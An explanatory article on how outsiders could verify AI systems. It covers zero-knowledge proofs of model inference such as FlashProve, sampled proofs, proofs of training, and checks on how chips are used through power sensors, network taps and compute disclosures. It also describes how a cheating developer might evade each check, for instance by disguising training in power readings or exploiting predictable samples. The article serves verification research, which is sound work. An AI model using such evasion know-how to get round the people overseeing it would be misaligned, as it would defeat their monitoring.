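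The auditor picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and uses them to combine the columns of C. The top row gives 3 × 19 + 5 × 22 = 167 and the bottom row gives 3 × 43 + 5 × 50 = 379. She then does the same to B, which gives 3 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 45 and 3 × 7 + 5 × 8 = 61. She multiplies A by those two results, which gives 1 × 45 + 2 × 61 = 167 and 3 × 45 + 4 × 61 = 379. This pair matches the pair from C, and she never multiplied A by B.

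If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, C would have given 384 and the check would have failed. But a developer who knew the auditor's numbers beforehand could have changed the bottom row to 48 and 47 and still passed, because 3 × 48 + 5 × 47 is also 379. The auditor must therefore choose her numbers after the developer has fixed C. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*, as in the payroll example, and she draws each number at random from the *p* possibilities. A wrong product then passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

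For tables this small, the check takes more work, with 12 multiplications instead of 8. In general, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, and the check takes 3*n*². When *n* is 4,096, the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million, nearly 1,400 times fewer.

### From one product to a whole model

Freivalds' test can't be used alone when the weights are secret, because the auditor has to see both tables. Modern proof systems keep the random challenge but apply it to committed data. The developer encodes each table as a polynomial, a kind of curve that passes through all the table's numbers, and commits to the polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if two lines agree at a point picked at random from billions, they are almost certainly the same line. More complicated polynomials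 can cross more often, but only at a tiny share of the possible points. An auditor can therefore test a statement about billions of weights by asking for values at a few random points. The commitment lets the developer prove that those values are right, and random masking numbers keep the values from revealing anything about the weights.

The checks then run backwards through the series of layers that the model uses to process text. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. The auditor can check the developer's statement about the last layer's output by checking two others, one about that layer's weights and one about its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the same step repeats until it reaches the prompt, which the auditor already has. The auditor checks the statements about weights against the commitment.

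Many systems handle the curved functions between multiplications with a public table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every input-output pair in its calculation appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 rows each.

In practice the developer can derive each challenge itself, without the auditor, by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It therefore can't know a challenge before fixing the data that the challenge tests. The resulting proof is a single file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

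These systems work with exact whole numbers, whereas AI chips round their results after almost every operation. A proof therefore usually covers a whole-number copy of the model, which may occasionally produce a different word from the version that customers use.

### How the cost fell

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer could prove a secret model's benchmark score. The models were tiny by current standards. A comparison by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, lists a maximum of 250,000 weights for that approach. Later systems handled far larger models:

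| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Hardware | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | under 15 minutes | A100 graphics processor | about 200 KB |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | about 25 seconds | ordinary processor, 32 threads | – |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | about 14 minutes (projected) | graphics processor (projected) | about 83 KB |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours | DGX Spark, a desktop machine | 93.6 GB |
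| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 58 seconds, or about 9 in a batch of 24 | one H100 graphics processor | 18.78 MB |

The figures for zkLLM and zkGPT appear in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), and those for VerInf appear in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). The rows differ in hardware and amount of text, so the table allows only rough comparisons.

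NanoZK's time is an extrapolation, because Wang measured complete model blocks only up to a width of 128 numbers, and GPT-2 uses 768. The more useful part of the work is the design, which proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so that many machines can work on one answer at the same time. DeepProve, another 2026 system, extended proofs to all the tokens a model generates for a prompt.

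FlashProve's 400 billion weights also make the progress look larger than it was. They belong to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. In each expert layer, a token goes through one shared block and one of 128 specialised blocks. FlashProve proves only the blocks that ran, checks that they were the right ones, and hides which they were. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 17 billion weights and zkLLM's 13 billion. On that basis, proving became roughly 15 times faster for a single request and up to 100 times faster in batches, partly because of a better chip. The proofs are also more than 90 times as large as zkLLM's.

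FlashProve's improvement over VerInf is clearer, because both systems produced proofs for the same model. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with FlashProve but took 17.7 hours with VerInf, which was longer than making the proof. An auditor with enough computer memory might as well have run the model instead of checking VerInf's proof.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Anthropic researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare, and released the code for anyone to use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the company calling it "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

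The developer takes about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, plus one proof for each request they want to check. Checking needs no graphics processor and takes 21 seconds even on a single processor thread, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

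One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, counting every token in a request's 1,024-token window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only that the first token after the prompt was the one the committed model scored highest. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, and the speed was about 39 tokens per second when counting only those reply tokens.

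The overhead figure of 70 to 95 times comes from Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100s. Per processor, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. But the comparison covers only vLLM's prefill stage, in which the model reads a finished text all at once. Writing new text one token at a time usually takes more computing per token, so the multiple would probably be lower if vLLM's time included writing a long answer.

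Some limits would matter in an audit:

- **Context:** A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or well under a thousand English words for prompt and answer together. Agents and reasoning models routinely exceed this. The limit doesn't look fundamental, since noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable announced early results in August with a window of 16,000 tokens.
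- **Decoding:** The main test covered only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its highest-scoring token. Chat services usually pick at random among the likely ones. Gong and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to commit publicly to the random seed so that the same choices come out again.
- **Rounding:** The test used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, converted to whole-number arithmetic. A developer that serves a different version might fail to prove honest answers.

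Rounding may be the hardest of these to handle in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even with greedy decoding, commercial services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. If an overseer tolerated a few mismatches, a developer could hide a few fake answers among them. Requiring the developer to serve exactly the version it can prove would be safer.

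The team checked most of FlashProve's security argument in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They proved that the protocol accepts true statements, rejects false ones except with negligible probability, and keeps the weights secret. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean that accepts only statements the theorem covers. The faster C++ program for everyday use agreed with it on every test proof. Constantin reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and that the team turned to Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

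Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. A bug in that program can't make a sound checker accept a false answer, but it could leak information about the weights, so the developer bears most of the risk.

### What one proof establishes

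A valid proof shows that weights matching a given commitment produce a particular answer when run on a particular prompt under specified rules. The checker learns the model's architecture but nothing else about the weights. FlashProve's checker also needs the full prompt, so a developer with a secret system prompt has to either reveal it or use a system that keeps part of the prompt private.

The proof does not show that the model is safe. Weights with a hidden backdoor satisfy the equations as easily as any others, and a harmful answer can have a valid proof. Gong and colleagues demonstrated that the proof also does not show how much computing went into the answer. The commitment is only a string of characters until somebody links it to a model that an overseer has tested.

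A proof also can't show that the developer has no other model, which limits one of the uses that Anthropic proposes. If governments agreed to slow the development of more powerful AI, they might require companies to use their chips for serving existing models and not for training new ones. Companies could then submit proofs of the answers they had served. But 孙 notes that such proofs would show only that the companies had served those answers, and couldn't rule out training at the same time. An overseer would have to account for all of a company's computing to rule that out.

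Two of Anthropic's other proposed uses fit the technology better. A developer could detect an intruder on its own servers, since altered answers would fail the check. It could also prove that a search found nothing, for example that a given model used a million tokens looking for security flaws in a piece of code and found none. At 39 reply tokens per second, proving that search would take one H100 about seven hours. With the present window, though, the developer would have to split the search into a thousand or more pieces, and a model given only a fragment at a time may miss flaws it would find in the whole program.

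### Proving a random sample

A developer is unlikely to pay 70 times as much to prove every answer, but an overseer can learn nearly as much from proofs for a random sample. If a developer fakes 1% of its answers with a cheaper model, each randomly chosen answer has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 300 answers in a sample are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the overseer catches the developer about 95% of the time.

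Making 300 proofs in batches of 24 would take one H100 about 48 minutes. Proving one request in every 1,000 would add 7 to 9.5% to the developer's normal GPU time. A large service could prove a much smaller share of its requests, because the number of proofs needed depends on the share of answers that are faked, not on the total number of answers. One H100 running all day could make about 9,300 proofs, enough to almost always catch a developer that fakes one answer in 1,000.

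Sampling is much worse at finding rare, targeted fakes. If a developer or an intruder alters ten answers to one important customer, and the overseer checks one answer in 1,000, the overseer has about a 1% chance of catching any of the ten. That customer would do better to demand a proof for every answer that matters.

The overseer must choose the sample after the developer has fixed its answers, for the same reason that the auditor in Freivalds' test picks her numbers last. A developer that knew the sample in advance could use the real model for those requests and one that costs less to run for the rest. To prevent this, the developer could record a commitment to each prompt and answer as it serves them, then publish one hash covering the day's record before the overseer draws the sample. FlashProve suits this arrangement because it returns the answer first and makes the proof later, on separate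 hardware.

A missing record has to count as a failure, or the developer could discard the records it can't prove. The log also has to be complete. If each customer gets a signed receipt with every answer, some of them can check that their own answers are in the log.

With delayed proofs, a customer may act on a tampered answer before anyone discovers the tampering. Delayed proofs also raise a privacy problem, because an overseer who checks a random sample of chats would normally have to read them. Customers could check their own answers and report only failures, but the overseer would then have to rely on volunteers. NanoZK's design lets the developer prove an answer without revealing the prompt, so an auditor sees only a cryptographic commitment to the prompt.

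Sampling can also reduce the computation needed to check a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the developer commit to all the intermediate numbers in a run, then reveal only a few, along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. One check is less certain to catch cheating, but repeated checks make detection more likely, and a penalty adds to the deterrent. For a regulator that can fine a company, this may be more useful than a nearly perfect proof of far fewer answers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead builds the check on multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption, though both add a lot of computation to an ordinary run of the model.

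Full proofs may also become practical. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Proving a test score

The same tools can prove a model's score on a test. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor first fixes the scoring rule and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the questions only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model and proves the resulting score. The score might measure how well the model predicts a set of texts, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or whether it performs equally well for two groups of people.

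Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures cover the main operations, measured separately, so they aren't times for a complete audit. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

However, this test protects only the developer's secrets. The developer sees all the questions, so the auditor needs new ones next time. This is a serious drawback when the questions are hazardous, whereas an enclave can keep them secret as long as nobody breaks it.

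An overseer could combine the two tools by running the secret test in an enclave on neutral premises, then using zero-knowledge proofs to check that the model answering customers has the same weights. The developer then wouldn't have to serve all its customers from enclaves. A proof system's commitment is a different kind of fingerprint from a file's hash, so the enclave would have to compute both from the same weights during the test. The overseer would also have to test the whole-number version of the model, because that is the version the developer's proofs can cover.

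### Proofs of training

An overseer may also want to know how a developer made its model, including the data and the amount of computing it used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but regulators depend on developers to report the number.

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it gave a particular answer. In each training step, the computer runs the model forward on some data, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. A leading model's training run can have millions of such steps. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network, according to Liang and colleagues. Another system, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning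 on a model with 13 billion weights, using a method that trains only a small add-on to the finished model. Even so, proving a million such steps one after another would take nearly eight years.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and co-authors that proving a training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

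One way around this is to prove less. Liang and colleagues' protocol, which they call a proof of training, proves only how the finished model performs. ZKPROV, a system from 2025, ties a committed model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. This might reassure a hospital that a medical model is linked to approved records. It is less useful against a developer that wants to hide something, because without proof of each step, it's hard to rule out that the developer also used other data.

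Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking random parts of the training run. Before training starts, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, the developer's chips continually hash intermediate results, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines. Without those devices, the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. An auditor signs off on the record before revealing the random seed that selects what to check. The developer then reruns the selected steps on its own hardware and proves that the results match the record.

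They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly the same numbers every time. The estimate leaves out the cost of making the proofs. The developer would also have to store the weights from many steps, at about 810 gigabytes a step.

Nobody has built the whole system. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expected a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months and listed thirteen unsolved problems. Their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centers, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. All three are already in use, and they say mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important for the most capable systems. A working prototype in 2029 might therefore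 verify a kind of training that leading developers no longer rely on.

Random checks also work less well for training than for answers. A developer gains little by faking one answer in a million, but if it swaps in different weights at one training step in a million, it replaces the whole model, and 300 random checks would have only a 0.03% chance of including that step. A swap might cause a sudden jump in the model's error rate or in the size of its updates, so an auditor should also check steps that look unusual. A careful cheat would spread the change over many steps, which would make each step look more ordinary but make random checks more likely to include an altered one.

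## How can outsiders check what a company's AI chips are used for?

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclave tests cover only the work that a developer submits to them, so an overseer enforcing a rule on AI development also has to account for the chips. Chips are easier to track than the other inputs to AI because a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips for months, while electricity has many other uses and a dataset takes up little space.

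*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared compute, the computing work a developer reports, matches the report and follows the rules. An accurate report can still reveal a violation, such as selling a model without a required safety test. The second is to confirm that there is no undeclared compute, whether on chips the overseer knows about or in an unknown data center.

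A cheating developer will look for the weakest check. If an overseer catches 95% of false reports but finds only 20% of secret data centers, the developer will build one, and the overseer's chance of catching the developer is about 20%.

### Adding up the hours

Suppose inspectors count 10,000 AI chips in a data center. In a 30-day month, those chips can supply 7.2 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The developer declares 6.7 million, including idle time. That leaves 500,000 GPU-hours unaccounted for, about what 694 chips could supply in a month.

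A developer with something to hide would probably not leave such an obvious gap. It would overstate the hours that its permitted work took. To catch this, the overseer can use recomputation, which means rerunning a random sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. The rerun also shows how long the work should take. In this invented example, the answers to customers are genuine, but producing them takes a fifth less time than the developer declared:

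| Use | Declared GPU-hours | GPU-hours after recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 4,000,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Training | 1,800,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Research experiments | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 6,700,000 | 5,900,000 |
| Capacity | 7,200,000 | 7,200,000 |
| Unexplained | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |

The overseer has 1.3 million GPU-hours to ask about, or 18% of capacity. This gap doesn't prove cheating, because software can run slowly for innocent reasons. Estimating how fast a job should run on a given cluster is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. The overseer also needs a power meter or something similar to confirm that the "idle" chips really were idle.

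The reruns need the developer's weights and data, so they would take place on a trusted cluster. The overseer supplies the machines and protects them from tampering, while the developer guards the building and lets only a short finding leave it. The overseer picks its sample only after the developer has committed to its records, as with zero-knowledge proofs.

Rounding differences also complicate reruns, but *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles them. Even if honest reruns differ in about one token in a hundred, an overseer who judges each answer separately could still spot an answer from a secret model, because it would contain mismatches throughout. Training is harder to check, and researchers are still working on tests for faked training records.

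Much of this approach comes from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which applied it to rules on large training runs.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle cover both tasks, so a developer that defeats one still has to get past the others. A 2025 United Nations brief proposes a similar mix of human audits, software records, hardware and whistleblower protection.

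| Layer | What it reveals | What it keeps secret | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code, model and data each chip used | The weights and data themselves, if the chip's protections hold | Basic features exist, but attackers can probably get around them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Everything except the agreed finding, if the analysis stays in a sealed room | Needs new devices and software |
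| Analog sensors | Power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, and from them roughly how much work ran and of what kind | Nearly all content, because the readings are coarse | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and decide to report | Matters outside an agreed scope | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what employees say | Topics outside an agreed list | Could start soon |
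| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepts find | Nothing by agreement | Already in use |

Features built into the chips could show most exactly what the chips are used for, since the other technical layers observe them only from outside. But these features share the weaknesses of enclaves, and replacing flawed chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million new H100 processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

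The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. Building a leading model takes many people, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Employees could meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, so that an employer couldn't easily tell which of them had reported something. Nobody knows how well this would work against a state that confined a secret project to a few loyal people. This approach will also get weaker as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a secret project will then need fewer people.

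### Does anyone need a device that both sides trust?

A network tap reads confidential traffic inside the developer's building, so the developer will worry that it contains a spying device and the overseer will worry that the developer has altered it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposal for a device that both sides vet. It would sit beside the AI chips, record a sample of the data they exchange and compare it with the declared work. Earlier versions went further and put each server in a tamper-proof case that would block forbidden work. Whoever controls this mechanism could abuse it, so its designers suggest that several parties approve any enforcement.

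To build trust in the device, all parties could agree on one simple, open design, watch it being made, and take random samples apart. But a tap that reads all the traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data center, and taps placed further away capture less. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the developer also has to share the key.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from June 2026, argues that researchers should largely give up on processors that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing the chemistry of its silicon but not its layout, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The draft adds that arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build shared electronics for nuclear treaties and succeeded only with very simple chips.

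In the draft's alternative, both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, which they can inspect in a laboratory. A passive splitter copies the light in a data center's cables. The taps hash the copied data and send the overseer only the hashes, which commit the developer to the data it keeps. Later the overseer picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer must load the matching data into a sealed evaluation room in its own building. Computers trusted by each side repeat the analysis there and check one another's output before anything leaves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a version of the same design on MIRI's website, proposes replacing the reruns with zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical.

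The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to install. Nobody has built such a system. A software bug or a cosmic ray could also cause a mismatch, so the parties would need a procedure for deciding whether a failed check was an accident. Otherwise, a party that cheated could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment.

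The draft's case against relying on a jointly trusted processor is persuasive, at least for an agreement between the United States and China. A FlexHEG might still suit a domestic regulator, because the regulator and the companies it oversees could accept the same manufacturer.

### Reading a chip's power cable

Sensors are easier to install than taps, and recent experiments show that they can help identify AI training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electric current of an Nvidia H200 processor as it ran seventeen open AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on labelled recordings identified AI training with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it hadn't encountered. It did worse against disguises missing from its examples, and detection of one fell to between 48% and 88%. A second test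 raised this to at least 98%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used software that learned only what permitted work looks like and treated everything else as suspicious, so the overseer didn't have to guess how a developer might disguise training. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways.

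Kimpson then ran the software as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The test recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

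The false-alarm figure offers limited reassurance because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the about 28 minutes the chip spent answering prompts, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 1,100 an hour in a data center with 10,000 chips.

The method also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the software to recognize that work and another to decide how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. When both sets left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an overseer would soon notice that something was wrong.

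If the developer secretly trains a model while the overseer is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. It may still raise no alarms during declared work, so the overseer may not notice the problem. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised run. It still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem. An honest mistake can do as much harm. When Kimpson included idling in the second set of recordings but not the first, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

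Kimpson therefore advises overseers to witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. He recommends several days because, in a further check, software given a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem, because they must establish that a template is a real warhead before they compare a weapon with it.

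An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be permitted computing that the developer forgot to declare. Kimpson tested the detector on one chip and one small model with 168 million weights, and didn't test it against a developer who adapts to it.

### How much work can a power meter miss?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on an Nvidia A100 to calculate an upper limit on how much work a developer could hide from an overseer who monitors power use. Power is an imperfect guide because the energy needed for one operation varies. For the declared work in the paper's main case, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A developer could declare work that might have needed a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the difference for undeclared work.

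In the worst case, a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. In that case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's time, and the remaining 58%, at double speed, gives 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

This limit assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. A schedule that the team constructed hid at least 0.41 of capacity, which is far too much for a treaty. When they assumed that the overseer could rerun the declared work under the conditions it had observed, along with other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059. Combining a meter with recomputation is therefore much stronger than using a meter alone. However, the readings came from the chip's own energy counter, and an overseer would need an external meter that the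 developer couldn't alter.

One power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one per chip. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate, using only two meter readings a second.

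They then tried eight ways of hiding training, and only one kind worked. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, hiding this way also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. These results come from simulated data centers, and the software would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

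### Asking companies to publish the breakdown

A domestic regulator could begin with the companies' own records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that each report matches the computing they can see and that the company has no other computing. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow down the development of more capable AI.

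Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure in four steps. The company logs each job's GPU-hours, who ran it and the type of chip used. It then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says don't make its AI more capable. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

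In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 64% of its computing on research that makes its AI more capable, 19% on serving customers, 4% on checking for misuse, and 4% on other research, while 7% is idle. The last 2% also serves customers, but the company then trains on the results, so they count it towards capabilities, for a total of 66%. Under a slowdown, the capabilities share would fall to 20%.

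This is a simple form of structured transparency. The public learns a few percentages, while the code, the datasets and most project details stay with the company and its auditor. But the auditor sees a great deal, and the method requires much more trust in people than the cryptographic tools do.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, though no company has tried the system. If the 6% is a share of all computing, a company that reported spending 20% on capabilities research might really be spending 26%, but an auditor could still distinguish 20% from 66%.

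Relabelling is probably the hardest problem to solve. Dean and Larsen would count any project with capability benefits as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A company could also have the work done on computers that the disclosure doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by disclosing the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, then move as soon as possible to channels with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. Executives are likely to check figures more carefully if they can be punished for getting them wrong.

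### Is checking inference enough?

Participants at the AViD workshop thought it best to start by verifying inference and leave the verification of training to later research. Enclaves and proofs can already help show which model is running, and inference consists of short jobs that an overseer can rerun one at a time. If an overseer could show that genuine inference had used nearly all of a data center's capacity, little would be left for training. Auditors could meanwhile test finished models without having observed their training.

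This plan falls short because companies now use inference to develop AI. Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference includes the company's own coding agents and the practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. An overseer could confirm that all of this output came from the declared model without noticing that the company was using it to build a better one. The overseer would also have to find out who requested the output and what happened to it afterwards.

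Lifland argues that checking training runs would not be enough either. If a rule only delays training, researchers can keep improving their methods, and AI may advance suddenly once training resumes. Others might also steal the unused methods. Lifland therefore wants to limit research computing as a whole, which would require overseers to tell different kinds of work apart. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also considers the split between training and inference too coarse and calls for evidence about individual jobs.

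Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes making large training runs impractical, since nobody can yet verify training directly. Its design divides a data center's chips into small groups and limits the traffic between them. Training depends on fast communication across many chips, so these limits would make it too expensive to train a model ten or more times the size of today's leading ones. This would be the first phase, followed by network taps and recomputation.

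The rule being enforced determines which workloads an overseer needs to check. Checking inference is enough to enforce a rule that customers must get the model that auditors tested. To enforce a limit on how fast AI improves, an overseer would also need to check training and at least some research.

### Chips that nobody declared

None of these methods helps with a data center that the overseer doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. They report that satellites can reliably find sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 processors, but may miss smaller ones.

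The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

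New chips are much easier to track, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later check random samples to see whether the chips are where their owners say. If that worked, they would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began.

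### If an agreement were signed now

Inspectors could start using the methods that rely on people almost immediately. Governments would declare their large data centers, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and interview the staff. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites, using satellite images among other sources, and employees would get a protected way to report violations. Companies could also start logging their computing for auditors within months, if governments required it.

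The technical layers would add less at first. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that developers could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments with power readings are part of that progress, but so far they cover only single chips and simulated buildings. Participants at the AViD workshop likewise thought many of the methods weren't ready to use at scale. Overseers could try out power meters and reruns of sampled inference, and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

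A simple rule would be much easier to verify than a subtle one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if monitoring leaves doubts about some chips, inspectors can have them switched off and keep checking that they stay off. Today's tools could enforce such a shutdown at known sites with reasonable confidence, but they could not reliably confirm that a busy data center was doing only permitted research, especially if a government was helping to hide prohibited work.

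Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which discusses how to turn shared safety goals into claims that each country can check. The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of governments and industry.

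Governments could start tracking chips before they agree on any of this. Inspectors may later have to search for any chip that leaves a factory without a record, and recording where chips are reveals much less than recording what they compute.

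## Can AI users and buyers of computing power be checked without being identified?

Counting chips and checking what they compute tells an overseer little about the customers who rent them from cloud providers, or about the people who use finished models. The usual proposal is to adopt the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks use to find out who their customers are and what they want the service for. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says cloud providers could check AI developers, and developers could check the people who use their models.

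But often the name doesn't matter. A cloud provider may only need to know that a customer has no owner in an embargoed country, and a developer may only need to know that a user is an adult or isn't someone it has already banned. Anonymous credentials can prove facts like these without revealing a name. AI companies still mostly ask for a passport, even though the mathematics behind these credentials dates from the 1980s and works well.

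### What customers have to hand over now

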